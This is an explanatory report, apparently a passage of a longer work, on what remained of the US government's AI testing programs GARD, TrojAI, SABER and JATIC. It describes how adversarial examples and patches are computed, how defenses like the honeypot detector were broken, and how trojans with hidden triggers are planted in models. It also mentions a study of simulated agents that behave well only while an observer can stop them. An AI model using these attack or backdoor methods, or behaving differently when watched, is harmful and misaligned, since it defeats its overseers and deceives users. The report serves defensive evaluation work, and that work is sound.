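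The number of volunteers would have been a serious obstacle. The test would need 224 people if each team had 32 and another 32 got no explanation. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the bug hunt, where average recall differed by more than one standard deviation, but two competent explanations would probably be much closer. A good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 178 people per group, by the common rule of thumb 16 / 0.3². One round in one area would then require almost 1,250 people across the seven groups, about two-thirds as many as the program supervised in four years.

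Later researchers would also have inherited less than they did from TREC. They could have reused the game, the bugs and the scoring rules, but they would have needed new volunteers for each new explanation, because people who have already seen the bugs can't look for them again. Even so, a shared bug hunt in each area would probably have been worthwhile. It would have given later studies a known set of mistakes to start from and a way to notice when satisfied users had missed most of them.

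## What remained of the adversarial robustness program?

DARPA's explainable AI program gave up its common test, but GARD, the agency's program to protect AI models from people who try to fool them, kept one. The developers of GARD's testbed stopped updating it in January 2024. A software library that IBM started before GARD still gets thousands of downloads a month.

### How to fool a model

Suppose a supermarket checkout uses a camera to recognize fruit and vegetables. Someone alters the photo of a mango so slightly that a person sees no difference, and the checkout charges for an onion. The altered photo is an adversarial example. For a model f and a picture x that belongs to class y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

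f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest change allowed. A common limit lets each color value move by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the change. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe the usual method, which works like this:

1. Work out, for every pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error.
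2. Move every pixel a small step in that direction.
3. Cut back any change that exceeds ε.
4. Repeat, for example 1,000 times.

A shopper can't edit the checkout's photo but could put a printed sticker on the mango. The sticker, or patch, has to work from different distances and angles, so it is usually much easier to see than altered pixels. GARD covered both kinds of attack, as well as tampering with a model's training data.

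### Who built the defenses and who tested them

DARPA planned to start GARD in December 2019 and run it for 48 months, until the end of November 2023, early in the government's 2024 fiscal year. In its call, DARPA describes the defenses as "the heart of the GARD program".

Bruce Draper, who managed GARD in its later years, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the program had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defenses, and companies did most of the testing. Intel was an exception, leading a defense team with Georgia Tech, according to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*.

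When DARPA released the program's test resources to the public, it credited five organizations (DARPA, 2021). The table shows what each contributed and whether it also built defenses.

| Organization | Contribution to testing | Did it also build defenses? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Six Technologies | Armory, the testbed | Under the call, the testbed's builder also supplied simple defenses for comparison |
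| MITRE | Datasets and scenarios | None that DARPA mentions |
| IBM | The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which Armory uses to run attacks and defenses | It distributed defenses in ART, many of them from universities |
| Google Research | A self-study course | Yes, but only weak ones for practice |
| University of Chicago | DARPA names no specific product | Yes, its researchers published at least one |

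The call had reserved scenario design for a government evaluator. DARPA credits MITRE with scenarios, so MITRE probably filled at least part of that role.

The rule against winning work on both sides kept the testbed's builder from scoring its own entry. The two sides still shared a library, ART, which supplied defenses to developers and attacks to testers. This made it easy to plug a new defense into Armory, but a mistake in the library could affect both a defense and its test.

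### One evaluation in Armory

Armory's *Scenarios* describes what the testbed can run. One of its first scenarios concerns a model that sorts aerial and satellite pictures by what they show:

1. **Scenario.** The model has to assign each picture to one of 45 classes. The test set has 100 pictures per class. A human operator might glance at the pictures, so the attack must not be obvious.
2. **Model.** Armory supplies DenseNet-121, a neural network trained on everyday photos and then adapted to pictures taken from above.
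3. **Attack.** The attacker calculates a single faint pattern in advance and adds it to every picture. A second version uses a visible patch that covers up to a quarter of the picture.
4. **Defense.** The system compresses each picture as a JPEG, the ordinary photo format, before the model sees it. Compression discards fine detail, which may include the attacker's pattern.
5. **Configuration file.** A text file called "resisc45_baseline_densenet121_adversarial.json" specifies the setup. The user types "armory run" and the file's location.

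Armory then starts a container with the necessary software, runs the evaluation and saves the scores. To test another defense, a researcher changes the file and runs it again. The results for this scenario were:

| | Clean accuracy (no attack) | Accuracy under attack, faint pattern | Accuracy under attack, patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 93% | 6% | 23% |
| JPEG compression | 92% | 40% | 21% |

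Compression lowers clean accuracy by one point and recovers 34 of the 87 points lost to the faint pattern. It slightly reduces accuracy against the patch.

DARPA's call turned such figures into two scores:

Defense figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P)

Improvement over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the accuracy with no attack and no defense. Under attack, the accuracy is P with no defense, M with the new defense, and B with an existing defense. The first score is 1 if the new defense restores all the accuracy lost to the attack. The second is above 1 if the new defense outperforms the existing one.

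For JPEG compression against the faint pattern, the first score is 34 / 87, or 0.39. On these averages, JPEG, a photo format from the 1990s, would have met DARPA's first-phase goal of 0.3 for images. The goal for the last phase was 0.95.

The existing defense limits how high the second score can go. If that defense is JPEG compression, even a perfect new one scores only 87 / 34, or about 2.6, but DARPA wanted more than 3 for images by the last phase. For sound and video it wanted more than 100, which is possible only if the existing defense recovers less than a hundredth of the lost accuracy. A team's chance of meeting these goals therefore depended heavily on how weak the existing defense was.

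### Why the attack has to fit the defense

The 40% in the table makes the defense look stronger than it is. The testers calculated the pattern using the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one, which assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. An attacker who did know could look for a pattern that survives it.

In Armory's video scenario, how well the defense works depends heavily on the attack. The model recognizes actions such as sports, and the defense is video compression. Against an attack that makes faint changes to the frames, compression raised accuracy from 0% to 81%. Against a patch covering a tenth of the picture, accuracy was 2% without compression and 1% with it. Reporting only the first attack would make compression look like a nearly complete defense.

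Researchers therefore came to expect tests with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed for the particular defense under test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, hardly any new defenses faced one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But developers usually ran these attacks on their own defenses, and often reused one that had beaten an earlier defense. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They used only existing techniques but applied them more carefully.

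The honeypot defense from the University of Chicago is a clear case. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted weaknesses in a model during training. An attacker's search tends to find these weaknesses first, and they leave a recognizable trace in the model's internal activity. A detector flags any input whose activity is too similar to that trace. In the original tests, it caught attacks almost perfectly.

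Shan and colleagues gave Nicholas Carlini of Google early access to their code. He reduced the detection rate to 0% without changing the pictures more than the original tests allowed. His paper, *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020), also reports an AUC of 0.02. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random attack picture as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would give 0.5, so a score of 0.02 means the detector nearly always rated the attack picture as less suspicious.

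Shan and colleagues added randomness and further checks, which stopped this attack. A year later, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) reported another attack that got past the honeypot detector, and the defense's developers confirmed that it worked. Both tests depended on an outsider who wanted the defense to fail and developers willing to help.

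Adaptive attacks are hard to build into a testbed. Armory's developers promise them for most scenarios in its documentation. But in its call, DARPA limited GARD to published attacks and told the performers not to invent new ones, although the testbed team could adapt published attacks to a scenario. Researchers can use a configuration file to repeat an attack exactly and check a result, but someone still has to design the attack. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

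That conclusion is becoming less true. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published defenses and asked them to write attacks. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. In the version published that July, several agents together broke 37%. The models behind these agents are now well over a year old, so current ones can probably do better.

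Language model developers now face the same problem with their own defenses, according to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026). The paper also describes a fault that no adaptive attack would reveal. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the defense could show a significant benefit in three of four cases or in none, depending only on what text the testers let it read. Testers therefore have to control what information is available to both the defense and the attacker.

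### The photos of printed patches

APRICOT, the best known of the GARD datasets, is older than the program. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes how 20 volunteers from MITRE photographed 60 printed patches with their phones in the summer of 2019, months before GARD's planned start. The paper's acknowledgments don't mention DARPA.

The 1,011 photos show the patches in ordinary public places. Each patch is meant to make an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in a picture, report something that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. One common detector reported a false object 77% of the time when the researchers pasted the patches into pictures digitally, but 38% of the time in the real photos. Tests that use only digitally altered pictures can therefore make a physical attack look much more effective than it is.

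The patches in the original APRICOT photos date from 2019 and target three particular detectors, so a defense can do well on them without being tested against an attack designed to defeat it. Armory later added Dynamic APRICOT, which has more than 1,000 photos with green screens in place of patches, so that software can insert a new patch into each photo and match it to the lighting. In Armory's baseline test, one attack made the detector report the intended object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

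APRICOT also has a weakness like that of DARPA's intrusion data, where detectors could recognize attacks by an irrelevant number. Braunegg and colleagues trained one model to find adversarial patches and another to find patches of random colored noise. On the APRICOT photos, the two did almost equally well, with average precision of 94.3% and 93.6% under a lenient rule for locating the patch. The second model was trained without adversarial patches, so it must have relied on features such as shape and bright colors, and an attacker could print a patch in duller colors.

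### What was still alive in 2026

Research code in this field decays quickly. When Carlini and colleagues assembled their benchmark, they found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get only 46 of them to run after a few hours' work on each. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. GARD's products have fared unevenly:

| Product | Latest evidence | Level of survival |
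|---|---|---|
| Armory | Last release November 2023, last code change January 2024 | Available |
| Armory-library, its successor | Last release June 2024 | Available |
| ART | Last code change December 2025, about 27,700 downloads in a month in 2026 | Maintained and widely downloaded |
| APRICOT | New labels and defense results in 2021 | Used for new results, at least until 2021 |
| Google's self-study course | 24 practice defenses reused in 2025 | Used for new results |

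Armory's developers worked to the program's timetable and named one version "Armory 0.18.1 for Eval 7" after an evaluation round, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. The last release came about two weeks before GARD's planned end. The project had 73 open issues and no activity in the previous 90 days when Ecosyste.ms checked it in August 2025. Armory lists support for Python 3.8 to 3.10, and support for Python 3.10 itself was due to end in October 2026. Armory may well still run, but users have to install old software first.

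Two Six Technologies intended Armory-library to continue the work as a simpler package without containers. DARPA and an Army contract for JATIC, a Pentagon testing program, funded it. The public version has had few users. Depscope's *armory-library* page showed three downloads a week in May 2026, all of which could have come from automated systems.

IBM released ART in 2018, before GARD began. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper said that the program "made it better". IBM later donated ART to a Linux Foundation group, though IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says that IBM's team still leads development. ART still had users after GARD ended because developers can test their own models with it whether or not DARPA is running an evaluation.

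pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted 1.9 million downloads of ART by June 2026. That figure is impressive but hard to interpret because it includes downloads by automated systems that reinstall the library for every test. Less encouragingly, the latest release was from July 2025, and OpenTrain dates the last change to the code to December 2025.

Since then, someone has reported a critical security flaw in every version up to that latest release, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. One part of ART loads model files without the necessary safety setting, so a malicious file could run an attacker's code. As of June, ART's maintainers had not published a newer release.

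APRICOT was useful to others at least for a while. *Segment and Complete* (2021) tested a new defense on APRICOT's photos. It also added outlines showing exactly which pixels belong to each patch, since the original labels were only rectangles.

Google's course contains simple versions of common defenses, all known to be broken, so that researchers can practice attacking them. Carlini and colleagues used 24 of these exercises as an easy test for AI agents, a use the course's makers probably didn't plan. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. The exercises are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with real research code.

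None of the four public products on DARPA's *GARD* page is a new defense. The university teams' defenses survive mainly as papers and parts of ART. Draper had not expected any of them to work forever. He hoped developers would build on ART so they could adopt each new defense as soon as it appeared.

### What SABER kept and changed

In March 2025, five years after GARD was due to begin, DARPA presented a 24-month plan to assess AI on the battlefield through red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses (Bastian, 2025). In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian argues that the military has no adequate tools or procedures for doing this in the field.

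Like GARD, SABER separates the people who build a system from those who test it. Blue teams provide existing ground vehicles and drones that use AI, and a red team tries to make them perform worse. The program also keeps GARD's focus on physical attacks and on repeating tests under harder conditions.

SABER differs from GARD in many other ways. GARD excluded military systems, used datasets and simulations for most tests, and relied on published attacks. SABER tests military systems in realistic exercises, and its teams are supposed to develop new attacks and combine them with other methods, such as electronic interference. SABER's main score rates the attackers instead of a defense. It is meant to rise when an attack does more damage, takes less time or costs less, and DARPA wants it to improve by 20% by the third experiment in each exercise.

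This brings SABER closer to the adaptive attacks that exposed the honeypot defense, because the red team can study a particular system and change its approach. But the separation between developers and testers is weaker for attacks, because a government team both develops them and measures their effects. Outsiders will probably also have less to check or reuse, because SABER's plan includes classified work, whereas GARD released its tools publicly.

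## What remained of the program on hidden backdoors in AI models?

TrojAI, an IARPA program that began in 2020, dealt with attackers who alter a model before its users get it, rather than altering the model's inputs as in GARD. These attackers plant a trojan, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*, program manager Kristopher Reese describes a model that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign when the stop sign has a yellow sticky note on it. The model reads other signs correctly, so an ordinary test won't reveal the trojan unless it happens to include the sticky note.

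The performers' main job was to write detectors, programs that examine a finished model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan. They had to do this without the model's training data or any knowledge of the trigger. IARPA lists four lead performers: the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, the contractor Peraton and the research institute SRI International. They finished in December 2024.

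### Four test teams and 19,264 models

The test teams came from NIST, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories. NIST ran the hidden tests. Staff from NIST and the two university laboratories also studied where the detectors failed. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), has chapters by the testers, the funded research teams and IARPA, so nobody outside the program judged the results.

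To score a detector, a tester needs models already known to have a trojan or not. The test teams trained 19,264 models for 27 rounds of testing and planted trojans in about half. Some models classified pictures of traffic signs, some classified reviews as positive or negative, and some detected malicious software in PDF files. In one round, a simulated agent crossed a grid safely unless it saw five squares of lava in the shape of a cross, which triggered its trojan and made it step into one of them. Only 194 of the models were large language models, but they took up a quarter of the storage space.

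For most image models, the testers added the trigger to some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels. They then checked that the model still did its normal job and that the trigger worked reliably. Another 28,235 models were spares or failed these checks, and more than half of them came from a single round on judging reviews. NIST released these leftovers in 2025. Its catalog entry, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), warns that they may be badly trained and unfit for their stated purpose.

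### One submission, from upload to score

Suppose a university team has written a detector and wants a score:

1. The team packs the detector into a container, uploads the file to Google Drive and shares it with NIST's account.
2. A server at NIST checks the account for new files at least every 15 minutes. It has to fetch the file itself because security rules forbid incoming connections.
3. The team can first try the container on a small set of public models. NIST's *System Architecture* sets a limit of 30 minutes for this debugging run.
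4. For the official test, the server copies the container to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that is sealed off from the others, and disconnects it from the network. The detector then has up to 36 hours to examine the hidden models.
5. The server scores the detector's answers and posts the result on a public leaderboard. Only the team that submitted the container gets the logs.

Cutting the network connection protects NIST from the team's code and keeps the code from sending the hidden models to the team. NIST had considered giving teams the test models but decided against it because people could then have looked for the trojans by hand, and IARPA wanted software that could work alone.

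This protection made it harder for teams to enter. Research code often works only when its author is there to fix it. If a container crashed on NIST's server, the team had to read the logs, build and upload a new container, and wait for the server to detect it.

### Why a cautious detector could beat a confident one

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector for each model according to the probability q that it gave to the correct answer:

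Penalty = −ln(q)

The score is the average penalty, so lower is better.

| Probability given to the correct answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |

Suppose two detectors examine the same ten models, and both are right about nine and wrong about the same one. The first always assigns 99% probability to its answer and scores (9 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 10, or 0.47. The second always assigns 90% and scores (9 × 0.11 + 2.30) / 10, or 0.33. The pass mark in the first official round was 0.3465, half the penalty for answering 50% every time, so only the less confident detector passes.

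Teams quickly learned to cap their probabilities and spent a lot of time adjusting them. TrojAI therefore changed its main score to ROC-AUC, the same measure Carlini used against the honeypot defense. In TrojAI, ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The two detectors in the example would get the same ROC-AUC because they rank the models in the same order.

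The change removed a distraction but also some useful information. Someone checking a single downloaded model has nothing to rank it against, so they need either a probability they can trust or a cutoff score above which to reject the model, and a high ROC-AUC provides neither.

### Scoring a repair

In 2024 TrojAI added rounds for repairing models, since throwing away an expensive model because of one trojan is wasteful. A repair can weaken the trojan but also damage the model's normal abilities. The testers combined both effects in a score called Fidelity:

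Fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. Say a repair cuts the attack's success from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.855:

Fidelity = (0.95 − 0.19) / 0.95 × 0.855 / 0.90 = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76

The repair removes 80% of the attack's success and keeps 95% of the accuracy, so it scores 0.76, the product of the two. A repair that removes the trojan completely but cuts accuracy from 0.90 to 0.684 gets the same score. A bank might prefer the first model and an army the second, so the two parts of the score are more useful than the product.

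On image models, SRI's best method scored above 0.9. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The best entry on the leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce scored only 0.52, and attacks on its repaired models still worked 66% of the time on average. An entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. Even these scores may overstate how well the repairs worked, because the formula counts a clean model as if the repair had completely removed a trojan, so a method can gain points by leaving clean models unchanged.

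### Did the teams overfit the hidden test?

The first official round had 1,000 public models for training, 100 hidden test models, and 100 more in a holdout set. Teams could submit to the hidden test roughly every 12 hours. At that rate, the 20 submissions in the first section's example would have taken ten days, compared with almost seven years in NIST's face recognition tests. The holdout set mattered more because teams had so many chances to tune a detector to the hidden test.

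In August 2020 NIST took every container that had passed the first round and ran it on the holdout set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reports that two of the four teams passed again, with scores as low as 0.22. The other two scored 0.40 and 0.41, above the limit of 0.3465. The organizers concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test. That is a fair reading, since each score was based on 100 models and had a margin of error of about 0.1, so the two failures may have been bad luck.

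The testers later studied the question more thoroughly by running each detector submitted in the February 2021 image round on the training, test and holdout models. Detectors often did better on the training models than on the hidden test and holdout models. For example, three early submissions by a team from Purdue and Rutgers did very well on the training models and poorly on both hidden sets. But scores were not much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not used repeated submissions to fit their detectors to the test set.

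The testers also ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two. All three rounds involved sorting pictures into classes, yet many detectors that did well in their own round did badly in the others. SRI's detectors from the February 2021 round, for instance, worked well there but not on the two earlier rounds. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved over time, and its last detectors also did well on the oldest round and reasonably well on the middle one.

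A detector can pass a round's tests and still depend on how that round's models were trained or what their triggers looked like. A holdout set can't reveal this weakness if the testers make it the same way as the test set, so somebody has to run the detector on models made differently. NIST's *Results* accordingly warned readers that a leaderboard score applied only to the dataset behind it and did not measure a detector's general quality.

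The program later dropped the holdout set from some rounds. None of its three language model rounds had one, probably because large models are expensive to train. The testers also released fewer training models over time, since a real buyer would rarely have hundreds of examples. In the language model repair round, teams got two models to practice on, and NIST tested their methods on 21 others.

### Clean models that look sabotaged

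The program's detectors mostly worked in one of two ways. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. It is fast, but usually requires training the detector on a collection of clean and trojaned models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that reliably makes the model give a particular wrong answer. If adding a small sticker to pictures of many different signs makes the model label them "yield", the model probably has a trojan. Trigger inversion takes far more computing but was arguably the more successful method in the program's tests.

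False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because ordinary models also have weaknesses that somebody could exploit. A model trained mostly on photos of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows. A model that sorts aerial photos may have learned that schools have soccer fields. An army could then build a soccer field on its base so that the model classifies the base as a school. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, since nobody planted them.

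The testers wanted to know whether natural trojans made the labels "clean" and "trojaned" meaningless. If a clean model has a weakness as strong as a planted trojan, it's unclear why a detector should lose points for reporting it. The testers took models from a traffic sign round and calculated small patches that would make each model misread a sign. In the trojaned models, some of these patches imitated the planted trigger. After the testers removed those cases, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked.

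The labels therefore made sense in that round, but only because the testers had insisted on strong trojans. A real attacker might accept a trigger that works half the time, especially if they can try it repeatedly. Such a trojan would be much harder to tell from an ordinary weakness.

The testers had also tried to reduce false alarms with adversarial training, which trains a model on altered inputs to make it harder to fool. But in several rounds, the clean models that most detectors wrongly flagged had, on average, received more of this training than other clean models. The pattern did not hold in every round, and the testers did not establish whether the training caused the false alarms.

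The testers also looked into a more worrying possibility, that agents would learn by themselves to behave well only while an observer could stop them. They used simple simulated environments that rewarded this behavior. No agent developed it by itself, although the testers could easily plant it. Because the environments were so simple, this is only weak evidence about more capable systems.

### Why language models are harder

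Reese and colleagues write in their summary that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also report that four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the program's first language model round, in April 2024, but that round was much easier than the problem they describe in the summary.

Trigger inversion works well on pictures because a program can change a pixel slightly and check whether the model's output moves closer to the wrong answer. Text consists of separate words or pieces of words, which a program can't change slightly in the same way. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 pieces has about 3 × 10²² possible five-piece triggers. The trigger also may not be a fixed phrase, since researchers have made trojans that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science.

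Weight analysis has trouble detecting a trojan in a large model because the trojan changes the weights very little compared with their normal variation. The method also needs many example models, which are expensive to make at this size.

In the April 2024 round, by contrast:

- The hidden test had only 12 models.
- The testers had made the models by further training an existing one. That makes weight analysis easier, because a detector can compare each model with the original.
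- Every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time.

The Software Engineering Institute tested how much the detectors depended on reliable triggers. It ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly in the round on models that NIST had left out because their triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. Weaker trojans had made much less difference in an earlier round on question answering, where the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

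Detection still seems to work for trojans that make a language model produce a fixed sentence. Purdue's detector BAIT tries to reconstruct the response that an attacker planted, instead of the trigger. Its developers report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models with such trojans, compared with 0.61 for older methods, though they trained 110 of those models themselves. A trojan that makes a model write subtly insecure code has no fixed sentence for BAIT to reconstruct.

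TrojAI's largest models had nine billion parameters, and the program did not test reasoning models or agents. Its results are therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could find a backdoor planted in one of the most capable general-purpose models.

### What people can still download and run

The reference models are the most useful thing TrojAI left behind. NIST published the training models during the program and later released some of the secret test models. In August 2020 it announced that it would publish the first round's test and holdout sets, and its *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* links to the 21 test models from the language model repair round. Anyone can now repeat these tests, but a good score means less than it did when the models were secret.

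Reese told SIGNAL Media that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center with no part in the program, had used the program's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI agents. He also said that much of the data seemed to have become a standard in research on backdoor attacks. He was describing his own program, but the firewall example is specific enough to count as use of the data for new results, at least until early 2025.

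The test harness is also public, but it was built around NIST's own computers, storage and Google account, so another laboratory would have to adapt it before running a similar test.

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* was still online in July 2026, but the newest leaderboard round it lists is from December 2024, the month the performers finished. Keeping old results online costs almost nothing, while running a new hidden test requires new models, staff and a machine that can work on each submission for up to 36 hours.

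TrojAI made some effort to keep the detectors usable. To get an official score, a detector's container had to have a standard interface with two functions, one that examined a single model and one that retrained the detector on a new set of models. In principle, someone could use a detector years later without its author's help. Teams that only wanted to try an idea could skip the retraining function and run their code unofficially on the same hidden models.

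But the interface changed when TrojAI moved from pictures to text in February 2021, and its server began to ignore all the containers that teams had already shared (TrojAI, 2021, *Round5 is Now Live*). NIST's *License* lets NIST staff use submitted containers for internal experiments and to design later rounds. However, a company that wants to check a downloaded model needs a detector it can run itself, and someone to update that detector for new kinds of models.

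Reese hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus program for AI models, or to an organization that certifies them as Underwriters Laboratories certifies electrical goods. In January 2026, a year after the performers finished, the final report still recommended that organizations create a red team or a certification body for this purpose.

### Later contests made entering easier

IARPA had opened the leaderboard to everyone, but Reese and colleagues admit that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped. They don't say why. Each team had to prepare a container and have a contact at an institution, which probably put some people off.

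A 2022 contest suggests there was more interest in the problem than TrojAI attracted. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes TrojAI as an earlier competition on the same subject. The contest's main task had much the same design as TrojAI, with hidden labels, ROC-AUC as the score, and 3,000 models, half of which had trojans. Across all tasks, 193 teams joined and 70 made submissions. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, provided the prize money.

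Entering was much easier because teams downloaded the test models, ran their detectors on their own computers and uploaded only the answers. This offered less protection than TrojAI's setup because a team could study the test models by hand. To limit tuning, the organizers accepted only five submissions per team on the final test set, according to the contest's rules page, *Tracks*. Teams could practice on a separate validation set up to five times a day.

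The challenge also asked teams to make trojans that would escape detection. The organizers used one of the best methods to train new models and asked teams to find the trojans. Three well-known detectors did little or no better than guessing, but two entries had a perfect ROC-AUC. One came from Indiana University Bloomington and the other from Di Tang, who worked on TrojAI for the same university. A trojan that defeats existing detectors may therefore be easy to find once someone builds a detector for it, just as a defense against altered pictures may fail once someone designs an attack for it.

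Describing the trigger was harder. When teams had to mark its position and shape, the best entry's answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 28%. This matters because a buyer who gets only a warning can't tell a trojan from a false alarm.

In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning, competitors tried to reconstruct 16 triggers from a single image model. One hundred volunteers then tried to recognize each trigger from eight options. A tool by TrojAI's testers had the second-highest recognition rate. With its reconstructions, 92% of the volunteers recognized a small picture of a clownfish, but only 13% recognized a trigger that gave the whole image the texture of jaguar fur, about the same as guessing.

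## Who took over the explanation, robustness and media forensics tools?

IARPA's TrojAI program ended with a recommendation that someone set up a body to keep testing AI models. For DARPA's explanation and robustness tools, a program to take them over already existed. In 2022 the Pentagon opened its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces. The office started the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which pays contractors to turn research software into test tools for military use. DARPA's media forensics programs, which dealt with faked pictures, video and sound, went first to NIST and then to a private nonprofit.

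### What JATIC pays for

CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* cites a report in which military programs were paying for their own test tools but wanted shared ones. The slides list three problems: testers lacked experience with AI, tools were hard to move between programs, and few imitated the conditions of real operations.

JATIC provides a set of Python libraries that testers can install and combine. The slides list eleven tools, five of which already existed as open-source projects. Three of those five had been part of DARPA's programs: the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) and the Armory testbed. CDAO hired the companies that already developed these three tools, Kitware, IBM and Two Six Technologies, so nobody had to learn the code from scratch.

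According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, the Pentagon requested $10 million for the GARD robustness program in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025. Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to CDAO, which could spread them across the Defense Department.

The handover changed who does the testing. In DARPA's programs, a test team compared systems from several performers. JATIC instead provides software to the military's own testers, and each office decides what to test and what score is good enough.

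### One model, two tools

Test tools from different developers use different formats for models and data. An office with ten models and six tools may need 60 adapters to try every tool on every model. With a shared format, it needs one adapter per model and one per tool, or 16 in all.

JATIC's shared format is MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a library from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It represents each item of data as an input, a target (the correct answer) and metadata (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2025), and it specifies how five kinds of component exchange these items. The table applies these five kinds to an invented model that sorts photos of ships.

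| Component | In the example |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 1,000 photos, each with a label such as "ferry" and a note of the camera used |
| DataLoader | Delivers the photos in batches of 50 |
| Model | Takes a batch and returns a score for each type of ship |
| Augmentation | Adds haze to the photos and passes the labels along |
| Metric | Calculates the share of correct answers |

A tester could then use the model with two of Kitware's tools:

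1. The tester writes a short wrapper so that the model accepts and returns data in MAITE's format.
2. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) adds haze to the photos. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* explains how to use such changes as MAITE augmentations. Say accuracy drops from 94% to 70%.
3. The tester gives the same wrapped model to XAITK, along with the hazy photos it got wrong. XAITK produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. One way to make such a map is to cover different parts of the photo and see how the score changes.
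4. The map might show that the model relies on the wake behind a ship, which haze hides.

Kitware says it is exploring this combination, using saliency maps to explain why a model fails when conditions get worse.

MAITE standardizes the connections between tools but does not supply a common task. If two offices use it with different photos, amounts of haze and pass marks, their scores will not be comparable.

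A shared format also creates work when it changes. Matching MAITE 0.5.0 required reworking the models, attacks, metrics, example notebooks and app in HEART, IBM's military version of ART, according to Safety CLI's copy of HEART's change log. MAITE has since reached at least version 0.9.2.

### Why the tools stayed with images

CDAO limited JATIC to testing AI models on their own, without the vehicles or weapons that contain them. According to the slides, it did so because model tests are useful to many missions, while the later stages of testing require knowledge of a particular field. CDAO chose to start with object detection and image classification, which assigns a label to a whole picture.

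The choice also suited the tools that JATIC had taken over. GARD's best-known tests used images, and Kitware specializes in computer vision. But image models were meant to be only the initial focus. The specialized interfaces in version 0.9.2 of MAITE still covered only those two tasks, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *protocols (by AI problem)*. Developers can use a third, generic set to build their own.

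MAITE's design probably makes it harder to extend to chatbots. *MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering)* describes a library for supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. The target for a photo of a ferry is obvious, but a request to summarize a report has many acceptable answers, so someone would have to decide what to put in the target field and how to compare a summary with it.

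DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that defense and intelligence agencies were looking for a new test harness for AI systems. They wanted it to run on classified networks and on computers with no outside connection, and to test new models automatically. This suggests that JATIC had not fully met the demand for shared test tools.

### XAITK and HEART

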